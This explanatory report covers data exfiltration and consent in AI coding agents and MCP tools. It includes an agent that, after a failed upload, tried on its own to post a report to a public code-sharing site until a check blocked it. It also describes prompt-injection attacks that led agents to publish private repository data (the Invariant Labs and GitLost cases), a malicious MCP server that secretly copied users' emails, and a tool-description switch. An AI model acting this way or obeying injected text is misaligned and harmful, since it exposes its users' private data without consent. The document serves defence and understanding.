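# Data exfiltration and consent in AI agents connected to tools, files and credentials

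## How AI agents reach files, tools and credentials, and what consent to a transfer covers

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as reading files, running commands or calling online services. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI work on a software project, usually with the access rights of the developer who started them. The language model normally runs on a provider's servers, so a coding agent has to send part of the project to another company to do its work. The tools and passwords it can access create other ways for data to leave.

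Data exfiltration is the movement of data to a place its owner did not authorise. Security specialists mostly use the term for theft by an intruder, but a wider sense is more useful for agents, because an attacker's trick, a vendor's upload routine and a mistake can each send the same file to the same outside server. In each case the owner loses control of it. Public cases from 2025 and 2026 include an email connector that copied its users' messages and a coding agent, Grok Build, that uploaded whole repositories. Whether such a transfer counts as exfiltration depends on exactly what the owner had agreed to.

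### From the developer's machine to the provider and back

Suppose a developer starts a coding agent in a project folder and types "fix this failing test". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a plausible sequence for nearly the same request, in which the agent runs the tests to find the failure, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. In a local session, all these steps happen on the developer's machine, but a model running elsewhere chooses each one, so the agent sends files to the model.

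*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange between a program on the developer's machine and a remote model as a loop. The program sends a request to the model provider, and the model replies with either text or a tool call, which names one action and gives its details. The program carries out the action, appends the result to the conversation and sends the next request. If a developer asks for a failing test to be fixed, the first request contains the developer's sentence and the second adds the test's output. Once the model has called for a source file, the next request adds the file's contents, which the model needs in order to repair the code.

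The text a user types can be a tiny part of what a coding agent sends. Paixão and colleagues redirected five coding agents to their own server and recorded the first request from each of 1,886 releases. In an example from Claude Code 2.1.243, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the request. Most of the rest was instructions and tool descriptions supplied by the agent, along with facts about the machine such as the working directory and kernel version. The researchers ran the agents in empty folders, so the requests contained no source code from a user's project. Users cannot tell what left their machine from what they typed, and the agents' interfaces generally do not display the full request. Some agents also send the prompt to a second, helper model for tasks such as writing a session title.

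The agent's access determines what data can end up in those requests. Anthropic says the agent can access the files in the starting folder and its subfolders, files elsewhere if the user permits it, the state of the project's version control, and any command the user could run. Access to commands is far broader than the rest, because a shell command can open whatever the user's account can open unless a permission rule or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) stops it.

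The destination can vary too. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists the routes from an agent to a model: the model developer's own service, a cloud platform that resells it, an aggregator that offers hundreds of models behind one address, or a relay that passes traffic on under an unrelated domain name. In most agents, changing a single configuration variable switches the route, so two developers using the same agent may be sending their code to different companies. A model that runs on the developer's own computer needs no outside traffic, but the agent's tools and commands can still use the network.

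### The other routes out

Some transfers happen whether or not the model needs to see the files. A program can upload material in the background, as Grok Build did. An agent that runs in the cloud needs a copy of the project there. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code on the web clones the developer's repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. This transfers every file in the repository, including those the model never opens.

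Claude Code also sends telemetry, which is automatic reporting on how a program performs. It sends Anthropic operational metrics such as latency and usage patterns, which Anthropic says contain no code or file paths, and it sends error logs to Sentry, an outside error-tracking service. The feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. The command can also open an issue in a public GitHub repository. A satisfaction survey may also lead to a request for the session transcript. If the user selects "Yes", the program redacts known patterns of keys and tokens and uploads everything else unchanged, including source code.

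A broad opt-out may not cover every transfer. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic for a safety check. The setting that turns off "nonessential traffic" does not affect this check, which has a separate opt-out. Sending the hostname discloses little, but a user who relied on the setting's name would wrongly assume it had stopped.

Companies sometimes add another recipient themselves by connecting agents to monitoring services that collect prompts centrally. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) argues that these services assume an organisation can forward its prompts, and that this assumption fails for coding agents because their traffic contains private source code, credentials and unreleased features.

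Tool calls are a less obvious way for data to leave. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. When the model fills in the details of a call, it can include anything from the conversation, and the tool's operator receives it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes between letting an agent read something and letting it share that information with a third party; permission for the first does not cover the second. For example, an agent can include a user's postal address in a request to arrange a delivery, but should leave it out of a product-support query.

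Finally, an agent can expose data by publishing it. Ordinary development commands push code to a shared server or release a package publicly, and the same command may be harmless or disastrous depending on the destination. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and the agent then tried to put the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. No attacker was involved, and the agent was trying to finish its task.

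### Repositories, secrets and access tokens

A software project is usually stored in a repository, which holds the current files and a record of earlier versions. Git, the standard tool for this, saves each set of changes as a commit. If a developer accidentally commits a password and later deletes it, the deletion is saved as a new commit, but the earlier commit still contains the password. Anyone who copies the full repository also copies the password.

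GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that rewriting a repository's history may leave the old commits in other people's copies, in cached pages on GitHub and in any pull request (a proposal to merge changes) that refers to them. GitHub therefore advises revoking the secret first, after which cleaning the history may not be worth the trouble.

Secrets are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems. Careful developers keep them out of the code, either in the settings of the running program or in a separate local file that they tell Git to ignore. This keeps Git from recording the file, but does not by itself stop other programs on the same machine, including agents, from reading it.

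Many developers are careless with secrets. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. More worryingly, over 64% of the secrets that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The company also found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP, of which 2,117 were valid, and it blames setup guides that tell users to paste keys straight into those files. About 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help leaked secrets, compared with 1.5% of public commits overall. GitGuardian cautions that this gap is not simply a failure of the tool, since developers still decide what to accept and publish. The company has an interest in reporting large totals, but its finding about old keys does not depend on how widely it defines a secret, because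 it retested credentials it had already confirmed as valid.

An access token is a secret that lets a program act for a person without the person's password. Its scope is the list of things it allows. A GitHub token can do whatever its owner can do, within the scopes granted to it. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two types. A "classic" token opens all of the owner's personal repositories and all repositories in the organisations that the owner can access. A "fine-grained" token can open only chosen repositories, with separate permissions for reading and writing. GitHub recommends the fine-grained type, though it still lacks some features, such as working across several organisations at once.

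In the failing test example, the developer has one project in mind, but a classic token on the same machine may give the agent access to fifty. The agent can then reach far more than the developer meant to share.

### Transmission, retention and training use

People who ask whether an agent "keeps their code private" may be asking about transmission, retention or training use, and a promise about one does not cover the others. Transmission is whether the data leaves the machine, retention is how long the recipient stores it, and training use is whether the recipient trains future models on it.

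Some business customers have zero data retention arrangements with AI providers, under which the provider undertakes not to store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. The developer's files still go to the model. For Claude Code, the arrangement also changes little about training, because Anthropic already excludes commercial customers' data from training unless they choose to provide it.

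According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the company may still keep data under a zero data retention arrangement where the law requires it, and may hold material from sessions flagged for policy violations for up to two years. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes third-party integrations from the arrangement, so whatever an agent sends to a third-party service through a tool call falls under that service's rules.

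### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

An attacker can sometimes use the routes described so far without breaking into anything, just by writing text that an agent will read. Such text is called a prompt injection when the model follows it as if it were the user's instruction. It might be in a web page, an email, a bug report from a stranger or the documentation of a third-party software package.

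Prompt injection works because a language model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text, with no built-in boundary between instructions and documents. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input to a website becomes a command to its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but David C thinks it may never be possible to fully remove the weakness in language models. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing its privileges, and advises designers to limit what the system can do after an injection succeeds.

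In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) names three conditions that together allow a prompt injection to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. When an agent meets all three, an attacker's text can direct it to fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Even loading an image from a web address is enough to send data out, because the address itself can contain the data.

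From the start, a coding agent can often read a private repository, take in bug reports and web pages written by strangers, and reach the internet through the terminal. Willison was particularly worried that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources. Each vendor can secure its own product, but no vendor is responsible for the combination a user puts together.

Defences have improved since he wrote. In a 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times, produced no successful attack on three Claude models running with an automated check on their actions. Attacks on OpenAI's Codex, which had a comparable check, succeeded in 5.83% of attempts. Willison called these "big claims" and said he would love to believe them. The results call for caution because the testers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude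 model, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the current one. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published attacks that worked in three or four runs out of five. Five runs are too few to estimate how often such an attack succeeds in general, but they show that the true rate is not zero.

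### The parts of a specific consent

When a user clicks "allow" on a coding agent's permission prompt, the click is weak evidence of consent to whatever follows. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans it presents. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for automated checks in place of prompts. More fundamentally, users can seldom tell from the command in a prompt who will end up with the data or how long the recipient will keep it.

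Data protection law requires an organisation to tell people, before they consent, who controls the data, what the purpose is, which type of data it concerns and that they may withdraw, according to the EDPB (2026), the board of European data protection authorities. Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's account of when a flow of information is appropriate, uses a similar list. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives its five parameters as the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions of the transfer. The paper classes prompt injection as a breach of the norms for appropriate flows. The framework applies equally well to accidents and vendors' uploads, because a flow can be inappropriate even if nobody intends harm.

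For agents, a specific consent has to answer five questions:

- Which data may move?
- Who may receive it?
- For what purpose?
- For how long may the recipient keep it?
- Can the person withdraw, and what happens then to the copies?

The fourth question is listed separately because its answers vary so much. Anthropic keeps a consumer's Claude Code data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. The same five questions apply to each of the following cases, as do the questions of who moved the data, whether a setting changed what the software or the provider's servers did, and what evidence could show it.

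A request to "fix this failing test" only partly defines what the developer has consented to. The developer has clearly agreed that the model provider may receive the test, its output and the surrounding code in order to make the repair. Whether the request covers a search through the rest of the repository is arguable. It is hard to argue that it covers old commits, unrelated projects or the password file, even though the agent can reach them. The request also sets no duration, which depends instead on account terms that the developer may have accepted long before. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general difficulty that the relevant contexts and norms are hard to identify in advance, because an agent can turn one instruction into actions across several services. Withdrawal of consent is the hardest part to honour. The developer can stop the agent at any moment but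 cannot recall what it has already sent, and if the data reached a public repository, GitHub cannot delete it from copies that other people have made.

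## The Model Context Protocol and the postmark-mcp server that copied users' emails

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It lets a developer write a tool once and offer it to every application that supports the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software development kits were getting more than 400 million downloads a month by July 2026. The number of developers is far smaller, because automated builds download the same kits repeatedly.

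### Hosts, clients and servers

An MCP connection involves three pieces of software. The host is the AI application that the user runs, such as a coding agent or a chat assistant. A server offers tools or data and may be a program on the same machine or a service on the internet. The host runs a separate client to manage its connection to each server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, decides which connections to allow and enforces the user's consent. Servers should receive only the information they need and should not be able to inspect one another.

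In an assistant with an email tool, the client first requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts, such as an email's recipient, subject and body. The host gives this list to the model along with the conversation. When the user writes "send Maria the March invoice", the model picks the email tool and fills in the inputs. The host can show these inputs to the user and ask for approval before the client sends them to the server with the tool's name. The server then does the work with its own code and returns a result, such as a confirmation that the email was sent. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its reply.

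The host knows what it sent and what came back. It does not see what the server did in between.

### Local servers, remote servers and OAuth

A local server is a program that the user downloads and the host starts on the user's machine. Unless restricted, it has the host's permissions, which are usually those of the user's account, so it can open the user's files and contact other computers even when no tool call requires it. It gets the passwords and keys it needs from its environment, the settings it receives when it starts.

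The Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires any host that offers one-click installation of local servers to show users the complete start-up command and get their approval first. It also recommends running these servers in a sandbox. Users can see from the command which program will start, but they can learn very little about what it will do.

A remote server runs on someone else's computer and cannot open the user's files by itself. It may, however, give access to an online account such as a mailbox, and for that it needs the account owner's permission. MCP uses OAuth, a standard by which an account's owner can approve an access token for a program. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange, which runs roughly as follows:

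1. The client contacts the MCP server without an access token. The server refuses, and directs the client to its authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser and requests certain scopes, such as permission to read files.
3. The user signs in on that page and approves the request. The host never receives the password.
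4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to every later request.

Each token is valid for one MCP server, and other servers must reject it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the user's token to another service. A server that needs data from another service must obtain a separate token. Without this rule, a thief could use a token stolen from one service to access others, and a service that received a passed-on token might log the request under the wrong program.

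OAuth controls which data the host can reach through the server, but not what the server's operator does with the data once it arrives. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and many implementations omit authentication, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

### The consent that hosts should obtain

Under the consent principles in the main Model Context Protocol specification, hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before they expose user data to a server, and again before they invoke any tool. They must not transmit data from connected resources elsewhere without consent. Users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. The principles cover the data and its recipient, but not how long a server may keep what it receives.

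The consent principles are also weaker than they look, because the specification gives words such as "must" and "should" their formal, binding sense only in capital letters, and the principles have them in lower case. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) does use the capitals. Under it, there SHOULD always be a human who can deny a tool call, and clients SHOULD show a tool's inputs to the user before sending them, to avoid malicious or accidental exfiltration. In standards of this kind, SHOULD allows exceptions where there is a good reason, so a developer can build a host that runs some tools without asking and still follow the protocol.

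The maintainers acknowledge that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is hard to avoid, because a protocol sets the form of the messages that programs exchange. A tester can check the form of a tool call, but no message can prove that a person read and understood a consent prompt. A server that receives a call cannot tell whether the user approved it, so obtaining consent is left to the developer of the host.

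### The confused deputy and consent for each client

The confused deputy problem is one consent problem that does have a technical answer. David C described it in language models, but it predates them and can arise in ordinary software.

In MCP, the confused deputy problem affects proxy servers, which connect many clients to one outside service, such as a cloud drive. The proxy may use a single identity with that service for all its clients. Once a user has approved the proxy, the service may leave a cookie in the user's browser and skip the consent screen next time. If an attacker registers their own client with the proxy and gets the user to open a link, the service recognises the proxy, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The attacker then gets the access, although the user had consented to a different recipient.

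The Model Context Protocol requires the proxy to obtain consent separately for each client. The proxy must record which clients each user has approved and check that record before it contacts the outside service. For a new client, it must show the user a page with the client's name, the access it wants and the address that will receive the result. The proxy should do this check because it can tell its clients apart, while the outside service receives requests only from the proxy.

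### The revisions of November 2025 and July 2026

The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added incremental scope consent. A client can start with only permission to read a mailbox. If the user later asks the assistant to send an email, the server rejects the call and names the missing scope, and the client goes back to the authorization server for approval. The user decides whether to allow sending when there is an email to send, which is better than approving a long list of permissions at the start.

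How much this helps depends on the server. If the server does not initially specify the scopes it needs, the client requests every scope the server advertises. When requesting more scopes later, the client should include those it already has so that it does not lose them. Permissions therefore tend to accumulate, and the procedure has no step for removing one the user needed only once. A demonstration against GitHub's MCP server exploited this kind of broad access.

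The revision of 28 July 2026 tightened the OAuth exchange. A host that connects to many MCP servers also deals with many authorization servers, and a malicious one may try to trick the client into sending it an authorization code that an honest one issued. The final Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog requires the client to compare the issuer named in the response with the issuer it recorded at the start. However, authorization servers are only recommended ("SHOULD"), not required, to name themselves in the response. If a server doesn't name itself and hasn't advertised that it will, the client proceeds without the check. The revision also bars a client from using its credentials with any authorization server other than the one that issued them, so the client must register again if a service changes its authorization server.

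The revision also changes when an MCP server can ask the user for something in the middle of a task, such as a username or a confirmation. Earlier versions only recommended that servers ask while handling a request from the client. In the final July text, a server can ask only in its reply to such a request, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. In its post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol explained that every question now traces back to something the user "or their agent" started. That qualification matters because an agent can start a call that the user never noticed. The internet security company Akamai agrees that the revision ends unsolicited prompts, but argues that it leaves developers to build the critical security boundaries themselves.

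The July revision also documents standard names for trace identifiers, which link the records that different programs keep of the same operation. An investigator can use them to follow a tool call from the host to the server and on to any service the server contacted. This works only if each program records its part, and because the identifiers are a convention, a dishonest server can leave records out.

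Finally, the revision deprecates Roots and Logging, which have some bearing on consent, and a third feature called Sampling. Roots let a host tell a server which directories or files to work with, and Logging let a server send log messages to the host. Both remain available for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt them. Developers can instead put the directory in the tool's inputs or the server's configuration, and write logs through the server's error output or OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for logs. Users lose little protection without Roots, because an unrestricted local server can open other directories whatever the host has told it. Putting the directory in the tool's inputs may even help a little, since a host that shows the user those inputs will also show the directory.

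The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now houses MCP, describes the July authorization changes as refinements of established OAuth practice. The changes make it harder for an access token to end up with the wrong party, but they do not restrict a server that the user has installed and trusts. To copy users' emails, the publisher of postmark-mcp only needed them to install and trust its server.

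### How postmark-mcp copied emails

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had put the code for an MCP server on GitHub so that AI assistants could send messages through the service. Postmark had not published that server on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, but on 15 September 2025 somebody else published it there under the name postmark-mcp.

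The package was a copy of the legitimate tool, and for 15 versions it worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that blind-copied outgoing emails to an address belonging to the publisher, which the other recipients could not see. The security company Koi noticed the change when its automated monitoring flagged the new version.

Users had almost no chance of noticing that their emails were being copied. In the code included in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), the email tool accepted a recipient, a subject, a body and some optional details, but had no input for a blind copy. After the model filled in the fields correctly, the server added the extra recipient, submitted the message with the customer's own Postmark token, and reported success along with the recipient and subject that the user expected. Showing tool inputs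 to the user, a recommended safeguard, would not have revealed the copying because the server added the address afterwards. The attack did not involve prompt injection.

In version 1.0.18, the code of which Snyk published, the package copied emails sent through its ordinary tool but not those sent through a second tool for emails based on templates. Koi's statement that it copied "every email" is therefore slightly overstated. The copied messages were exposed in full, including any attachments, password-reset links or invoices.

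Koi contacted the publisher, who did not reply but had deleted the package from npm by 25 September. The next day, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, listed the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards. Deleting a package from the registry does not remove it from users' machines, so installed copies kept sending emails to the publisher until users uninstalled them. Postmark said that it had no involvement and that its services were unaffected. Nobody had broken into Postmark, but its systems delivered the copied emails because they handled them as ordinary messages from a paying customer.

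### Downloads and the estimate of copied emails

Koi reported 1,500 downloads "every single week", while The Hacker News gave a total of 1,643. These figures are compatible because the package was available for only about ten days, so one week could easily account for most of the total. Koi's figure therefore does not represent a rate sustained over many weeks.

Other packages may be legitimate "for months" before they turn malicious, as Koi also warned, but the harmless versions of postmark-mcp were current for about two days. Snyk dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives the same dates for the upload and for version 1.0.16. The package probably couldn't have earned much of a reputation in that time, and its resemblance to Postmark's real tool probably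 did more to win people's trust.

The widely repeated estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day is an extrapolation. Koi started with 1,500 weekly downloads, assumed that 20% were in active use, treated the result as 300 organisations, and assumed that each one sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure is a count, and it is a poor measure of users because one developer can download a package many times and automated systems download packages too. Koi presented the result as a guess. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* later gave the starting figure as 15,000 users, which looks like a slip, since 20% of 15,000 is 3,000, not the 300 organisations in the same article.

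The email logs of Postmark's customers may contain better evidence. The copies went through the customers' own accounts, so the logs could show the additional recipient, and Koi and Snyk both advised users to check them for it. A host's record of its tool calls would not help, because the address was never in the call.

### Why approval did not cover the later version

A user who approved an email through this tool agreed to have Postmark deliver a particular message to a particular person. The publisher's code also sent the message to someone else, for a purpose the user did not know about, and the tool had no setting to prevent this. Some users had been misled from the start into thinking they were installing Postmark's own software.

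The approval still applied after the update because version 1.0.16 offered the same tools with the same names and inputs, so neither the user nor the host could see a change. If the command that starts a local server names a package without a version number, the package manager may install a newer release without asking for confirmation. More generally, the NSA says that a server the user already trusts can often change its capabilities or its access to data without new approval, and that users are often unaware of the change.

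Under MCP, when a server's list of tools changes, the server should notify clients that have subscribed to such notices, and they can fetch the new list. The rules for this notice do not require the host to ask the user again.

The NSA cites a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a host that also had a WhatsApp tool. The server presented a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it after the second use with one that caused the host to expose WhatsApp messages. A host could detect this switch by saving a fingerprint of each description when the user approves it, and could ask for approval again if the description changes. This check would have missed the change to postmark-mcp, because its publisher changed only the code. Changes to a remote server are even harder for users to detect, because the operator can change the code at any time and there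 is no package to inspect.

### Version pinning, signatures and outbound limits

Version pinning means installing one exact version of a package and keeping it until the user decides to change. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 or earlier would have been safe, but a user who first installed it after the malicious release and pinned the latest version would have kept the malicious code. Pinning ensures that an approval applies to specific code, but somebody still has to check that code.

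A waiting period would have worked better in this case. Since the package disappeared after about ten days, a rule against installing any release less than two weeks old would have excluded every version. But the rule also delays urgent security fixes, and it relies on someone like Koi finding the problem in the meantime.

In a signed registry, a digital signature shows which account published a package and that nobody has altered it since. The publisher of postmark-mcp made the malicious change, so a signature on version 1.0.16 would have been valid. A registry that verified the company behind each package would have been more useful, because users could have seen that postmark-mcp did not come from Postmark.

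A package published under a company's real npm name can still be malicious. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* lists three malicious versions of an MCP server published under the npm name of Postman, a company unrelated to Postmark. The entry links them to the Shai-Hulud attacks, in which intruders compromised packages from several well-known publishers.

Outbound limits, which restrict the addresses a program can contact, would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because an email tool has to reach Postmark and the stolen copies went the same way. Snyk advised users to block the publisher's domain on their networks. This is a sensible precaution, but it would not have stopped the copying, because Postmark's servers delivered the emails and the user's machine didn't need to contact that domain. To catch the theft, a company would have needed to inspect the message on its way to Postmark and compare its recipients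 with those in the approved tool call.

Such limits are more useful against cruder attacks. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded an npm package whose name imitated the official MCP server's for Postgres, a common database. As soon as a user installed the package, it sent out information including the machine's name. A rule that allowed installers to contact only the package registry would probably have blocked this. A host's permission prompts would not have helped, because the code ran during installation, before there was any tool call to approve.

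## Private repository data exposed through GitHub's MCP server

The postmark-mcp theft depended on a malicious server, but private data can also leak through a legitimate one. In May 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an AI application read and change a user's repositories. The researchers made an agent publish the contents of private repositories without altering the server or stealing a password. They used a test account and did not report a theft from any real user.

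### The demonstration of May 2025

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) used a test account with one public repository, which held a Pacman game, and several private ones, which held personal projects and sensitive information about the account's owner. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, running Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model.

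Any GitHub user can post an issue (a bug report or a request) on a public repository. The researchers posted one that contained a prompt injection. When the account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the malicious one, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public repository. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

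According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the pull request only proposed a change to the project's readme file, and the private details never entered the file. They still leaked, because anyone can read a pull request on a public repository as soon as it opens.

Invariant's researchers called the fault architectural because every component had worked as its makers intended. The server returned only data that the owner's token allowed, the pull request was valid, and the owner had approved the tools. The researchers concluded that GitHub could not fix the fault by patching the server. This seems right, since the server receives valid requests from an authorised account and has no way to distinguish those prompted by the owner's wishes from those prompted by a stranger's text.

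GitHub's MCP server also meets all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta by itself, since it lets the agent read private files, read text written by strangers and post publicly. The attack did not require any other tool.

The host's record is better evidence here than it was for postmark-mcp. It would contain the text of the issue, the requests for private files and the full pull request, in the order they occurred. GitHub's records are more ambiguous because the server acts with the owner's credentials, so the pull request comes from the owner's account.

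### What a broad token and a narrow token permit

GitHub says its MCP server works "across any repository you have access to", and the server's token limits that access further. Suppose a developer has a public repository called "game" and a private one called "accounts", and a stranger posts a malicious issue in "game". The developer could give the agent a token for all repositories or one for "game" alone. The developer could also use the server's read-only mode, which Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) presents as an option for people who do not want to grant write permissions.

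| Agent's access through the server | Reads issues in "game" | Reads files in "accounts" | Opens pull requests in "game" | Can move private text from "accounts" to "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All repositories, read and write | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Game" only, read and write | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| All repositories, read-only | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the token covers only "game", the stranger's text may still mislead the agent into opening a foolish pull request, but the agent has no private text to put in it. A token that covers only "accounts" would also prevent the leak, because the agent could not write to "game". Read-only mode prevents it too, but the private files still enter the conversation, and another connected tool could send them elsewhere.

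Of the three tokens, only the broad one lets the developer ask the agent to copy a bug fix from "accounts" to "game", but it cannot allow that transfer without also allowing the theft. Because the token grants permission to read one repository and write to another, it also lets the agent move data between them. Information flow control addresses this by checking where data came from before a program sends it on.

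Invariant Labs recommended limiting agents to the repositories they need, and offered a rule that allows only one repository per session. Under this rule the developer can keep the broad token, but once the agent has read an issue in "game", the software blocks any call that names "accounts". This would also block the legitimate bug fix. The company sells the software that enforces the rule, so its claim that ordinary tokens are too rigid deserves some scepticism.

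A narrow token also does not restrict what the agent can reach without it. A coding agent on the developer's machine may find a copy of "accounts" on the disk, or a broader token in a settings file, and use either without going through the MCP server.

### Whether a careful user could have refused

By default, Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call, so the owner of the test account could have stopped the leak. The request concerned a public game, so a call to open a private repository should have looked odd. The owner could also have stopped the leak at the pull request, provided that the application showed its full text and the owner read it.

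Invariant Labs replied that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring individual actions. The researchers gave no figures for this, and DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents it as their suspicion. Heise online thought the demonstration assumed "a certain recklessness" in the user, but called this assumption "probably not too far-fetched".

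Careful users could have avoided the leak, but that is a weak defence of the design, because a user who chooses "always allow" approves future calls without seeing their contents. A developer might reasonably turn the setting on for the file-reading tool while working on "accounts". If it covers the whole tool, it will still apply a month later when a stranger's issue leads the agent back to the same files, even though the developer never agreed to the resulting transfer of data.

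DevClass notes that confirming every call protects users only if they check all the details of each action, which becomes burdensome when an agent makes many calls. Approval fatigue is a predictable result, and a tired user could miss a few lines of private text in a long and otherwise sensible pull request.

### Secret scanning and lockdown mode

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning for exposed secrets in the inputs of tool calls that its remote MCP server makes to public repositories. If the scanner finds one, the server blocks the call and gives the user a link to proceed anyway. According to GitHub's documentation, the protection is on by default for public repositories and also blocks secrets in the AI's responses.

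Secret scanning can catch many keys because they have a recognisable format, but it would probably not have stopped any of the disclosures in Invariant's demonstration. A salary and a plan to move abroad are ordinary text, as are descriptions of unreleased features, customers' names and most source code. When GitHub announced the feature, it warned that scanning "won't stop non-secret data leaks" or leaks through channels it does not cover.

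That December, GitHub (2025) added controls that address the cause more directly. Users of the remote server can now enable individual tools, so a developer who only wants help reading issues can leave out the tool that opens pull requests. The server also sanitises content by default to protect against prompt injection. Sanitising can remove concealed text, but an attacker can write an injection in plain sentences that a filter cannot easily distinguish from a genuine bug report.

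The December release also introduced lockdown mode, an optional setting for public repositories. It hides issues, comments and pull requests from the agent unless their authors have push access, meaning permission to change the repository's files. Lockdown mode would have kept the malicious issue in Invariant's scenario from reaching the agent, because the attacker did not have push access.

Lockdown mode has a serious drawback for open-source projects. DevClass called an early proposal for the same filter "interesting but crude" because it would probably remove many useful contributions. Strangers report many of the bugs in public software, and sorting those reports is one of the chores maintainers most want to give to an agent. Lockdown mode suits a developer who uses the agent mainly for their own team's work.

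GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the lockdown checks. A server shared by several people could run the checks for all of them with the credentials of whoever had signed in first, so its decision about which content to trust could depend on the wrong person's access.

### GitLost and agents in automated builds

GitHub Actions runs automated tasks, such as testing a project whenever somebody changes it. In 2026 GitHub launched Agentic Workflows, which let a team describe a task in ordinary language and have an AI agent carry it out in GitHub Actions. In July the security company Noma reported that it had made such an agent publish private data, and named the flaw GitLost.

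The data flow was almost the same as in Invariant's demonstration. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) explains that the workflow Noma tested started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue, replied in a comment and could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. Noma's issue led it to post a private repository's readme file in a public comment. According to SecurityWeek, unauthenticated outsiders could carry out the attack, so the attacker needed no password or account in the organisation.

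The reply about careful users is weak here, because automated workflows are meant to run without anyone watching, and nobody reviewed the comment before it was posted. Whoever set up the workflow chose to let it read the organisation's other repositories, and that was the closest anyone came to consenting. That person may have sensibly wanted the agent to consult related code when answering a question, but that purpose does not include publishing the code.

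Accounts of GitLost differ on how much GitHub is to blame. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix the flaw, and criticises GitHub for not documenting it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* places more blame on the workflow's excessive permissions. GitHub had already published guidance to grant as little access as possible, and had designed the system to pass an agent's privileged changes through separate, more restricted jobs.

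Both accounts can be right. The organisation could have prevented this leak by limiting the workflow to one repository, just as the owner of "game" could have with a narrow token. But the safeguard on the agent's output also failed, because posting a comment was a permitted action and the private text was inside the comment.

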